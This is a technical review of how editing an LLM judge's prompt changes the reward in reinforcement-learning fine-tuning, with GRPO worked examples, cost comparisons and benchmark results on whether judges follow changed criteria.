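# Changing the training objective by editing judge prompts instead of retraining reward models

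## How a written instruction becomes a reward

Most language models go through reinforcement learning late in their training. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a set of prompts. A scoring method gives each response a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. The choice of scoring method therefore largely determines the training objective.

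No program can check whether advice or a summary is good, so for such tasks developers have usually taken the reward from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. A newer practice is to take the reward from a general-purpose language model, the judge, which receives written instructions on what to look for. The judge prompt is the full text sent to the judge (instructions, criteria, answer format and any examples). To change the objective, a developer can edit this prompt instead of collecting new choices and training a new scoring model. Whether this works depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the prompt and how closely the policy follows the scores. One risk is that anyone on a team can edit the prompt in a minute, so it can change without anyone having decided to change the objective.

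### Preference labels and the reward model

The older method starts from preference labels. A labeller reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 33,000 such labels and Meta's Llama 2 chat model about 1.4 million.

A reward model is a language model with its output layer changed so that it produces a single score, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. Developers fit it to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

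P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. The training loss for one label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the labeller chose:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point above the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores one point below, so training pushes the two scores apart in the labelled direction. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss depends only on the gap between the scores. Adding the same constant to every score therefore leaves it unchanged.

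This loss does not include the labeller's reasons. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardAnything* that annotators often work from written guidelines, but most datasets keep only the outcome of each comparison. The reward model has to learn the criteria from those choices, and it can learn the wrong ones, such as preferring longer answers when the labellers cared about accuracy. The model stores these criteria in its weights, not in text that someone could edit, so the usual way to correct them is to collect new labels and train again.

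### From a score to a change in the policy

With a reward in hand, the developer trains the policy π to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The first term is the average reward over prompts and the policy's responses to them. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The penalty is needed because any reward is an imperfect measure of what the developer wants, and a policy optimized strongly enough will find responses that score well but aren't what the developer wants. A larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref.

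*AgentMath* (2025) leaves out the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. Both train models to solve mathematics problems, where answers can often be checked against known ones. A judge's opinion of an essay is probably easier to exploit, so leaving out the penalty may not work there.

The algorithm behind most of the work on judges as rewards is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and each response gets an advantage:

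A_i = ( r_i − mean of the group's rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the group's rewards )

The update makes a response more likely if it scores above its group's average (a positive advantage) and less likely if it scores below (a negative advantage). Every token (word or piece of a word) in a response has the same advantage, and a clipping rule limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability. Earlier algorithms needed a separate trained model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which requires sampling many responses per question. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64.

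GRPO therefore makes no use of a score taken by itself. It uses only how the responses in a group compare.

### Three places for a written principle

A principle is a written statement of what makes a response better or worse, such as "the response is concise". Developers have put principles at three different points in the process described above.

A written instruction can enter training through the prompt of an AI labeller. In place of a human labeller, a language model compares two responses according to a principle, and its labels train an ordinary reward model. The best-known case is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which draws its principles from a written constitution. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) describe the reward-model step as a form of distillation, since it transfers the labeller's judgements into a second model's weights. Editing the principle during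 policy training therefore doesn't change the reward.

An instructable reward model is trained to give scores, but it takes the principles as input along with the prompt and the response, so they can be edited without retraining it. Sun and colleagues built one by pairing each training comparison with a sample of principles, some deliberately reversed, so that the right score depended on the wording of the principles. Yu and colleagues make this dependence explicit by writing the scoring function as S(P, Q, X), where P is the principle, Q is the prompt and X is the response.

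The remaining option is to prompt an off-the-shelf language model with the principles and have it score each response while the policy is training, without a specially trained scorer. Lee and colleagues call this direct-RLAIF. Their judge rates each response from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each, then rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

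| Where the principle sits | What the developer must redo when it changes |
|---|---|
| Prompt of an AI labeller | Edit the text, relabel the response pairs, retrain the reward model, train the policy |
| Input of an instructable reward model | Edit the text, train the policy; retrain the reward model as well if it cannot apply the new principle |
| Judge prompt, used during training | Edit the text, train the policy |

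Training the policy appears in every row.

The choice between training a reward model and using the labeller's scores directly also affects the result. Lee and colleagues compared a reward model trained on an AI labeller's preferences with direct scores from a labeller of the same size, on a summarisation task. Human annotators preferred the summaries from the directly scored policy 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues hypothesise that distilling preferences into a reward model loses information, and that the reward model goes stale because it learned from the early policy's responses but has to score the later policy's. The comparison covers one task and one small labeller, so it is weak evidence for a general ranking of the methods, but it suggests that a developer can get an editable reward without giving up quality.

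### The judge as a function of its text

The direct judge's reward can be written as

r(x, y) = J(x, y | R)

J is the judge, whose weights stay fixed throughout. R is the editable text, which is everything in the judge prompt except the particular x and y under review. An ordinary reward model has the form r(x, y), with no conditioning text like R, and the only way to change it is to change its weights.

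Published work uses similar notation. *Grad2Reward* (2026) conditions the reward on a single criterion and its weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores responses against a rubric, or list of criteria, in two ways. In the implicit version, the whole rubric goes into the prompt and the judge returns one overall rating. In the explicit version, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion separately, and a program outside the judge computes the weighted share of criteria met, with a weight of 1.0 for an "essential" criterion and 0.3 for an "optional" one. Raising the optional weight from 0.3 to 0.7 would change the reward without changing the judge's prompts.

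R is the convenient part to edit, but it does not determine the reward alone. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with each of five judges on the same medical and scientific rubric datasets. The choice of judge alone produced a substantial spread in the trained models' scores. The full reward definition includes the judge model and its version, the judge prompt, the decoding settings (how the judge's output is sampled), the parser that extracts a score from that output, and the rule for combining scores.

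### One principle through one training step

Suppose R asks the judge to rate from 1 to 10 how succinctly a response conveys the necessary information. The example below follows Gunjal and colleagues' procedure, but with made-up scores and four responses instead of sixteen.

The prompt is "Why does ice float?" The policy writes four answers: a single sentence about density, two sentences with an offer of further help, a full paragraph, and a page that moves on to lakes and icebergs. The judge scores them 9, 7, 5 and 3. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Gunjal and colleagues first rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1, which doesn't change the advantages. The update then makes the two short answers a little more likely and the two long ones a little less likely.

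The developer then edits R so that the judge scores how fully the response explains the reasons. The same judge gives the same four answers scores of 3, 4, 6 and 9. The advantages become −1.09, −0.65, +0.22 and +1.53, and the update pushes the model towards the page about icebergs. Changing one line nearly reverses the training signal, without new labels or a new reward model.

Other edits change the scores without affecting training. Suppose the developer adds "be strict", and every score under the original wording drops by two points, to 7, 5, 3 and 1. The advantages stay the same because GRPO subtracts the group's mean score. An edit that makes the judge uniformly harsher or more lenient therefore has no effect on the policy, even though it changes the average reward. To affect the policy, an edit must change the order or relative spacing of the scores within a group.

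If the judge gives all four answers a 7, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the principles in the prompt, however plainly they are stated. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations must avoid dividing by it; *OR Else* (2026) sets a small positive floor. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves a related result for rewards that combine a judge's score with a test of whether a solution works when executed. If the judge's score is constant across a group, the test alone determines the ranking, and this holds approximately when the score is nearly constant.

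The answer format can cause a milder form of the same loss. If R asks only for a true-or-false verdict on whether the response is concise, the four answers might earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The single sentence and the two sentences with an offer of help are now tied. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training small models with true-or-false verdicts and with ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings. The models trained with ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, a modest edge, and the ratings were not consistently more accurate as judgements. Still, the line that sets the answer format is part of what the policy trains on.

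These edits change the values of J(x, y | R) as soon as someone saves the file, but they leave the policy's weights and answers unchanged. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that a judgement used as a training reward has its effect only once the model's parameters have been updated. A single update also does little. Gunjal and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000005, and Lambert describes runs of thousands or even millions of batches.

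An edit in the middle of a run also applies to a policy that the earlier text has already shaped. A policy trained for a long time on succinctness may answer nearly every question in one sentence. The judge can only score what the policy writes, so if all the answers in a group are single sentences, it has little basis for ranking them under a new principle that favours full explanations. The advantages may then reflect small accidental differences until the policy happens to write something longer.

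## The argument for editing, and what an edit still costs

The case for editing judge prompts fits in three lines:

1. With a judge, the training objective is a text, because the text determines which responses earn a high reward.
2. The judge follows the text, so changing the text changes the reward to match.
3. A new objective therefore needs a new text, but no new preference labels and no retrained reward model.

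This conclusion covers only the reward; the policy still has to learn from it.

### Who makes the argument

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) made an early version of the argument for editing. One of its four reasons for using written principles was to save time by "obviating the need to collect new human feedback labels when altering the objective". Another was transparency, because people can read ten or so principles but nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels. The paper's method saved only some of this time. It replaced human labels for harmlessness but not for helpfulness, and changing a principle still meant relabelling and retraining.

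Yu and colleagues go further and argue that a sentence of text should be enough to switch a reward model from one setting to another. A customer service chatbot may need brevity and a research assistant may need detail, so the same two responses should earn different rewards in the two settings. They compare reward models with instruction-following language models, where one model handles many tasks without separate training for each.

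OpenAI makes the same case for content moderation in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which presents two open-weight models that take a set of written rules along with the content to classify. (OpenAI calls the rules a "policy", unrelated to the policy in reinforcement learning.) A conventional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and isn't given the rules behind the labels, so, OpenAI writes, "updating or changing the policy requires re-training the classifier". The company first built the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, whose rules it can update in less time than retraining a classifier would take. It often launches a model under strict rules and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. However, safety reasoning takes a lot of compute, up to 16% of the total in some recent launches.

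OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test of how well these models follow written rules. The test supplies several sets of rules at once and counts an answer as correct only if it is right under all of them. The larger model scored 46.3%, the smaller one 43.6% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. The general-purpose models that OpenAI started from scored about 32%, so much of the ability to apply written rules came from extra training. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better.

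Moderation is also an easier case than training, because an edited moderation rule applies to the next message the model checks, while an edited reward affects users only after a training run.

### From a changed guideline to a changed policy

The table shows what a team has to do to make its assistant give shorter answers by editing a judge prompt or by retraining a reward model.

| Stage | Retraining a reward model | Editing a judge prompt |
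|---|---|---|
| Write the guideline | Rewrite the labellers' instructions | Rewrite the judge prompt |
| Collect judgements | Label many new response pairs and audit samples of the work | Label a small set of responses for testing |
| Prepare the scorer | Train the reward model | Tune the prompt on the labelled set; refit any weights that combine scores |
| Check the scorer | Compare its scores with labels kept out of training | Compare its verdicts with labels kept out of tuning |
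| Train the policy | Run the reward model on every response | Run the judge on every response |
| Evaluate the policy | If it is wrong, revise the instructions or labels and repeat | If it is wrong, revise the prompt and repeat |

Editing a judge prompt still requires human labels, because a prompt that looks better may perform worse. Lee and colleagues measured how often verdicts from several labelling prompts agreed with human preferences. More detailed instructions raised agreement on summaries from 76.1% to 77.4%, but left agreement on helpfulness almost unchanged. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed summary prompt then cut agreement to 69.8%. Most people would expect examples to help, and only the comparison with human labels revealed the drop.

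The labelled set can be fairly small. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, tuned their prompts on 518 labelled completions, and could refit the weights on their judge's scores in a couple of minutes on a laptop. But tuning on a very small set risks overfitting. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of revisions to a judge that rated code quality, tested against 54 expert-labelled repositories. The revisions failed to fix the judge, and the tuning fitted a subset of ten cases better than human judgement in general. The paper concludes that "Rubric text is advice", which a judge may weight, dilute or ignore. It describes constraints on the output, such as making the judge write its reasons before its score, as more reliable.

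Running the judge also takes time and compute. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), each training step requires B × G judge calls, for B prompts with G responses each, and these calls take up most of the elapsed time. Comparing responses in pairs can raise the number of calls. Yu and colleagues point out that ranking ten responses this way can take 45 calls, while scoring them one at a time takes ten. The added training time is sometimes modest. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), adding a judge lengthened training by 33%, from 8.8 to 11.7 hours. Because the judge also occupied a fifth GPU, total GPU time rose by about 66%.

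A team has to pay for a policy training run whether it edits the judge prompt or retrains the reward model. The main run in *RubricEM* (2026) used 10,368 GPU-hours over 20 days. Each batch needed 256 calls to score responses and another 32 to write rubrics. After a week the researchers halved the number of machines because the judge's API had become the bottleneck. A smaller model or a shorter run would cost far less.

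Rewriting the judge prompt while the policy trains adds further work, because each new version must be written, validated and used for rescoring. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives 25 hours for a run with a fixed rubric and estimates of 51 and 60 hours for two methods that keep revising it.

### Four responses and an edit that half works

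Even a clear edit may not change which response training favours most. Suppose a prompt has four responses: A is accurate and brief, B is accurate and detailed, C is inaccurate and detailed, and D is inaccurate and brief. The original judge prompt gives accuracy and detail a weight of 0.5 each. The team changes the weights to 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for brevity. The judge reads these weights and returns one overall score, so nothing outside the judge ensures that it applies them exactly.

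The table gives each response's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets. The mean reward is 0.5 in every column.

| Response | Original prompt | Edited prompt, followed fully | Edited prompt, followed halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accurate, brief | 0.5 (0) | 1 (+1.31) | 0.75 (+0.82) |
| B: accurate, detailed | 1 (+1.41) | 0.7 (+0.53) | 0.85 (+1.15) |
| C: inaccurate, detailed | 0.5 (0) | 0 (−1.31) | 0.25 (−0.82) |
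| D: inaccurate, brief | 0 (−1.41) | 0.3 (−0.53) | 0.15 (−1.15) |

Under the original prompt, a short correct answer ties with a long wrong one. Yu and colleagues tested their instructable reward model on this kind of comparison. Its accuracy was 82.5% when the principle mentioned only correctness and 81.6% when length served only to break ties, but notably lower when the principle treated the two as equally important. A principle asking for "accurate and detailed" responses, with no order of priority, could do worse than one saying only that good responses are preferred.

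The edited prompt breaks the tie. If the judge follows it fully, A moves to the top and C to the bottom.

The last column shows a judge whose scores move only halfway from the old values to the new ones. A and D have gone up and B and C have gone down, as intended, so a developer who checked only the direction of change would approve the edit. The edit has some effect, since A now has a positive advantage, which it did not have before. But the team wanted brief answers to score highest, and B still ranks first, so training still pushes hardest towards long answers.

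If the judge moves a fraction t of the way, A scores 0.5 + 0.5t and B scores 1 − 0.3t, so A overtakes B only when t is above 0.625. The threshold depends on the weights, but the general lesson is to check whether an edit changes the ranking of the responses as well as their scores.

### Conditions the argument depends on

The halfway judge fails on criterion following, which is how far a judge's verdicts change as the stated criterion requires. Line 2 of the argument depends on the judge doing this well. In the example, the judge's verdicts have to make more than five-eighths of the required change before the edit achieves its purpose.

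The judge should also ignore changes in wording that don't change the meaning. Suppose "brief" moves the judge halfway, while "concise" moves it three-quarters of the way. With "brief", B beats A by 0.85 to 0.75, but with "concise", A beats B by 0.875 to 0.775. The team would have chosen between two objectives by choosing a synonym, probably without knowing it. Wording sensitivity here means how often verdicts change when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning.

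An edit should also leave the rest of the judge's scoring unchanged. A judge told to value brevity might score short answers more leniently in general and treat D as if it were accurate. D's reward would then be 1 instead of 0.3, the same as A's, and training would reward short wrong answers as strongly as short right ones.

This risk grows with the size of the edit, and edits can be large. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), a language model revised the rubric for a judge of clinical notes, using eight labelled notes at a time. The researchers required it to base every substantive change on a disagreement between the judge and the reference labels. Even so, all six accepted rubrics were complete rewrites. The choice of notes also affected how strict the rubrics were. Those revised from one sample gave the minimum score for any invented vital sign, while those revised from another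 only capped or reduced the score.

The remaining condition is that the policy responds to the new reward as the developer intended, which it cannot do if it never writes a brief answer. Suppose a group contains two responses like B and two like C. The original prompt gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the edited prompt gives them 0.7, 0.7, 0 and 0. Both sets of rewards produce the same advantages (+1, +1, −1 and −1), so the edit has no effect for that group even if the judge follows the edited prompt exactly.

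A policy can also learn things that nobody asked for. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an experimental version trained against a reward model that writes out its verdicts on helpfulness. When the task called for English, the share of outputs in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the Indian-language source instead. The reward model could not see the policy's hidden reasoning, and the length of that reasoning drifted. This reward model was trained rather than prompted, but a prompted judge also could not assess anything missing from its input.

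The same project shows that the weights a team specifies may differ from the ones used in training. The developers specified a 70:30 mix of prompts scored by the reward model and prompts with checkable answers. But the policy almost always solved or almost always missed too many of the problems in the pool. Such problems give GRPO little to compare, and filtering them out changed the mix.

### Reward models can be cheap to update too

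The argument for editing judge prompts rests on the assumption that retraining a reward model is expensive. That was fair when each new reward model required a new labelling campaign, but several methods have since cut the cost.

One way to retrain with fewer labels is to start from a reward model that can already compare responses fairly well. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) adapted such a model to summarisation with 3,000 labelled comparisons and reached 75.6% accuracy, against 77.8% for a model trained on all 92,000. How well this works depends partly on the model's earlier training data. In a separate test with 5,000 labels, removing summaries from that data lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 67.4%.

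Other methods need even fewer labels. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a reward model that learns a set of features and represents each user as a weighted combination of them. Fitting the weights for a new user takes a few dozen ranked pairs and a logistic regression, but the weights can only recombine features the model has already learned. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) avoids further training by using a few labelled examples to steer a model's internal activations.

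*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a model shown only which of two responses someone preferred cannot adapt robustly to unfamiliar preferences. The proof covers adaptation from examples in the model's input, so it doesn't rule out retraining on a few thousand labels.

Labels have become cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. *Codifying the Judge* (2026) replaces the AI labeller with 80 automatically generated programs, which relabelled 20,000 pairs for about a fiftieth of what GPT-4's labels would have cost. Reward models trained on the programs' labels did better on an outside benchmark than those trained on GPT-4's.

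Editing looks less favorable when the comparison includes the compute needed to run the judge. In *DecomposeRL* (2026), a training run took 240 GPU-hours with a 32-billion-parameter judge. With a set of small trained judges, it took 48 GPU-hours, plus 24 to train the judges once, and accuracy fell by about half a point on the main tests and a point on two others. K runs would therefore take 240 × K GPU-hours with the large judge and 24 + 48 × K with the small ones.

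That formula applies only if the criteria stay fixed, and a team that keeps editing would change them. If every run followed an edit and needed newly trained judges, the small judges would take 72K hours, still less than a third of the large judge's total. The large judge would use less compute only if each retraining took more than 192 GPU-hours. Human work on labels for the new criterion could narrow the gap, but the large, editable judge clearly needs more compute.

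*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It trained a small scorer on 500 labelled responses at a cost of about $2.43. The scorer used 2.33 hours of judging time, compared with 24.98 for a larger prompted judge, and produced the better policy (0.643 against 0.594 on a science benchmark). According to the paper, the scorer can be reused only within the same rubric setting, but at that price a team could afford to train a new one after each edit.

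So the reply shows that changing a reward model need not be slow and expensive. It is a weaker objection to writing objectives as text. The $2.43 covered GPT-4o's labelling of responses against a written rubric, so changing that scorer's criteria would still begin with editing the rubric, followed by automatic relabelling and a short training job. If GPT-4o misinterpreted the new rubric, the scorer would learn its mistakes.

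The one practical advantage a prompted judge still has is that a developer can try new wording on existing responses within minutes and discard it before training anything. A team could use a prompted judge to settle the wording, then train a scorer that takes less compute to run for long-term use. OpenAI already combines the two approaches in content moderation, where small trained classifiers select the content that Safety Reasoner then checks against the written rules.

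## Tests of whether judges follow a changed criterion

New wording in a judge prompt will usually change some verdicts on existing responses, but it is harder to tell whether the right ones changed. An experimenter can test this by keeping the prompt and the responses to it fixed, changing only the stated criterion, and checking the judge's verdicts against a separate set of labels for each criterion.

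Ordinary accuracy scores can't show whether a judge follows the criterion it is given. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues showed this in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) by running GPT-4 Turbo on Preference Bench, a set of 1,998 comparisons that each come with a criterion. The model matched the labels 85.4% of the time without seeing the criterion and 86.0% of the time with it. The better response was usually better under any sensible criterion, so a judge could ignore the one it was given and still score well.

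### Pairs in which the criterion decides the winner

Pitis and colleagues built Reasonable Preference Reversal, a dataset that doesn't have this loophole. Its more than 20,000 items come in pairs with the same prompt and the same two responses, but with criteria that favour opposite responses. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response about vitamin C and the topping's Canadian origins should win if the criterion is nutritional and historical facts, and the response about restaurant sales should win if it is economic impact. A judge that ignores the criterion will get about half of the items right.

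One version of the dataset states the criterion in a short sentence. The other describes a situation from which the judge has to infer it, such as a student writing the essay for a nutrition class. The table gives the percentage of items each scorer got right.

| Scorer | No criterion | Criterion stated | Situation described |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 70 billion parameters | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
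| Llama 3 Instruct, 8 billion parameters | 49.4 | 85.0 | 74.5 |
| UltraRM, a conventional reward model | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| Reward model trained partly on this dataset | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| People (100 items) | – | 97 | 95 |

These are good results for 2024, and they show that a one-sentence edit can reverse a judge's verdict. But GPT-4 Turbo generated the data, using prompts designed to produce labels that people would agree with. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that this made the items rather "easy" once the judge has the criterion. Matching keywords would nearly be enough to judge the pizza example correctly. UltraRM came within three points of GPT-4 Turbo without special training in reading principles, which also suggests that the items didn't require much interpretation.

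The drop in the last column matters more for editing judge prompts. If all of GPT-4 Turbo's errors came from picking the same response under both criteria, 90.1% would mean that it failed to switch in about a fifth of pairs, and 74.8% would mean about half. Adding "our users are busy nurses" to a judge prompt therefore seems riskier than adding "prefer answers a reader can act on within a minute".

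### A wider range of principles

Yu and colleagues tested subtler principles with RABench, a benchmark of 50 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style. Ten language models responded to each prompt, all trying to follow the principle, and the scorer has to rank their responses. The benchmark contains 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairwise comparisons.

| Scorer | Pairs ordered correctly |
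|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything-8B, the researchers' instructable reward model | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, the model from which they trained RewardAnything | 71.3% |
| Three conventional reward models | 63.0%, 64.8% and 71.4% |
| RewardAnything-8B with its reasoning switched off | 73.9% |
| A version trained and tested without principles | 67.4% |

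The last row is the right baseline for the others. A model that was never given a principle still ordered 67.4% of pairs correctly, probably because some of the ten writers produced better responses under most principles. RewardAnything beat chance by 32 points, but only about 15 of those points came from having the principles. GPT-4.1's 82.5% should be interpreted the same way, though nobody measured how well GPT-4.1 would do without the principles.

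The answer key is also weaker than a set of human rankings. Four language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored and ranked the responses, and an algorithm kept the orderings that most of them agreed on. Three of the four also appear in the table, so their results partly measure agreement with their own rankings. RewardAnything had a similar advantage because its training data came from the same kind of consensus on 150 other principles. The advantage didn't guarantee a high score, as Gemini's 72.8% shows.

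Two people then checked each ranking, and the researchers kept only those that both accepted. The two agreed 89% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This check probably removed the worst errors, but accepting a proposed ranking is easier than producing one, so RABench mainly measures agreement with a model consensus that people found reasonable.

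Yu and colleagues also tested a principle that put factual accuracy above style and length. They used RM-Bench, an existing benchmark whose hard comparisons pair a correct, concise response with an incorrect one that has more detail and formatting. RewardAnything got 84.4% of the hard comparisons right. Skywork-Reward, a conventional reward model, fell from 89.3% on easy comparisons to 52.6% on hard ones, and GPT-4.1 fell from 85.7% to 69.5%. The researchers report giving the principle to the other models as well, so telling a judge to put accuracy first did not make every judge do so.

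### Human labels and a strong baseline

In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) built PrincipleBench, a benchmark of 487 comparisons labeled by people. In each comparison, one response satisfies a stated principle and the other doesn't, and all three annotators agreed on both labels. They also corrected RewardAnything's overall RM-Bench score from 86.4% to 83.1%, because the results had been averaged incorrectly.

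The team trained a model to answer yes or no to whether a response satisfies a principle. The reward is the log-probability of "yes" minus the log-probability of "no". This model got 91.6% of PrincipleBench right. A conventional Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on the same prompts and responses but given no principles, got 89.5%, a difference of about ten comparisons.

The benchmark's principles help explain that baseline. They concern incorrect information, missing information, missed requirements, repetition, irrelevance, awkward phrasing and answering in the wrong language. Almost everyone dislikes these faults, so a model of general human preference will penalise them without instructions. The principles helped more where general preference was a poor guide. On answering in the right language, two existing reward models from NVIDIA scored 66.7%, while the principle-reading model scored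 87.5%. However, the team's own Bradley–Terry model scored 83.3%.

Another experiment in the same paper better isolates the text's effect on verdicts, which was clear but modest. Wang and colleagues normally gave their model a principle suited to each category of test question. When they replaced all of these principles with "accuracy of information" and left the model's weights unchanged, its score fell from 76.3% to 70.9% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons mostly about correctness, and from 83.6% to 81.9% on RM-Bench.

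Results on RABench and PrincipleBench seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps. RewardAnything scored eight points lower on RABench with reasoning switched off. On PrincipleBench, the NVIDIA team's reasoning model scored 83.8%, well below the team's model that answers without reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that training that rewards correct answers leads reasoning models to give correctness too much weight when the principle concerns something else. But their two models started from different base models, and RewardAnything had learned to depend on its reasoning before the researchers removed it. Neither comparison shows what happens when a developer asks an ordinary judge to reason.

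### Criteria that oppose the judge's usual preferences

The principles above mostly describe qualities that a language model would already rate highly. Pitis and colleagues tested the opposite case by adding an instruction to find bad examples and give poor responses higher ratings. They applied it to Preference Bench and to 1,000 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. A judge that followed the instruction would disagree with the original labels about as often as it had previously agreed with them.

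| Judge and dataset | Agreement, no added criterion | Agreement when told to prefer bad responses | Agreement if fully reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, Chatbot Arena | 72.0% | 39.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Preference Bench | 85.4% | 30.9% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B, Chatbot Arena | 72.7% | 69.8% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B, Preference Bench | 88.3% | 86.5% | 11.7% |

GPT-4 Turbo's judgments shifted about three-quarters of the way to a full reversal. The small Llama model's judgments hardly changed, even though it had handled 85% of the ordinary criteria correctly. Testing a judge on agreeable principles would not have revealed this problem.

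Developers rarely want to reward bad answers, but they sometimes want answers that judges tend to mark down, such as a blunt correction, a one-line reply to a complicated question or an admission that the model doesn't know. Prompt edits that favor such answers are probably the most important to test, because developers are most likely to write them when the existing reward is pushing the policy the wrong way.

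In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which pairs medical conversations with criteria that clinicians wrote. They kept the responses fixed and had a language model reverse the meaning of each criterion, so the judge should have reversed every verdict. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for responses by Google's Gemma model and 32.2% for responses by Meta's Llama.

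Those results are very poor, but the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model much weaker than the best ones of 2026. When the researchers kept the criterion but replaced a response written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of cases. Much of the failure may therefore come from weak basic judging ability, or from faulty reversals, which an equally small model wrote and which were checked manually. The result is still relevant to teams that choose a small judge to save compute.

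Other judges also have trouble with changes to the response. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges in four domains with small edits that either preserved or altered the relevant meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts when they should and 0.319 for changing them when they should. They tended to detect edits that made a claim broader, but largely missed those that made a claim more certain. Chen and colleagues didn't change the criterion, but a judge that can't detect added certainty can't enforce a new principle against overconfidence, however well the developer words it.

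### Criteria that judges mix up

An edit to one criterion should affect only the scores for that criterion. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* with 1,000 texts and 18 kinds of deliberate damage, each aimed at a particular quality. Spelling mistakes, for example, should lower a text's score for grammar but not for how much information it contains. GPT-3.5 scored the original and damaged texts on 11 criteria.

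Spelling mistakes lowered the grammar score by 3.65 points, as they should, but also lowered coherence by 1.16 and informativeness by 0.61. Contradicting the source text lowered the score for avoiding contradictions by 3.68, but also lowered grammar by 2.78, although the sentences were still grammatical. Swapping sentences around should have lowered the coherence score, but it fell by only 0.15. GPT-4 was better at detecting the intended damage, but that damage also affected its scores on unrelated criteria more.

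Hu and colleagues then varied how they described each criterion, from the bare name to a detailed definition with examples of faults. People's judgements changed with the level of detail and best matched the researchers' expectations (94.4%) with the detailed definitions, but GPT-3.5's scores stayed almost the same. The researchers suspect that the model relied on its existing understanding of words such as "fluency" and made little use of the definitions. Definitions did help with less familiar terms, such as "non-hallucination". Telling the judge to consider only the given criterion brought slight, unstable improvements.

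The natural way to fix a misunderstood criterion in a judge prompt is to keep its name and write a longer definition, but this had very little effect in these tests. Giving the criterion a new name that doesn't already have a strong meaning may work better, though Hu and colleagues didn't test that as a remedy.

Later models separate criteria better, but still imperfectly. In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 1,425 human judgements on 425 prompts that included images. For each pair of responses, people chose a winner under several criteria, such as completeness, factual accuracy and clarity, and in most cases the criteria favoured different responses. The researchers then asked 25 judges about one criterion at a time, so only the criterion changed between calls.

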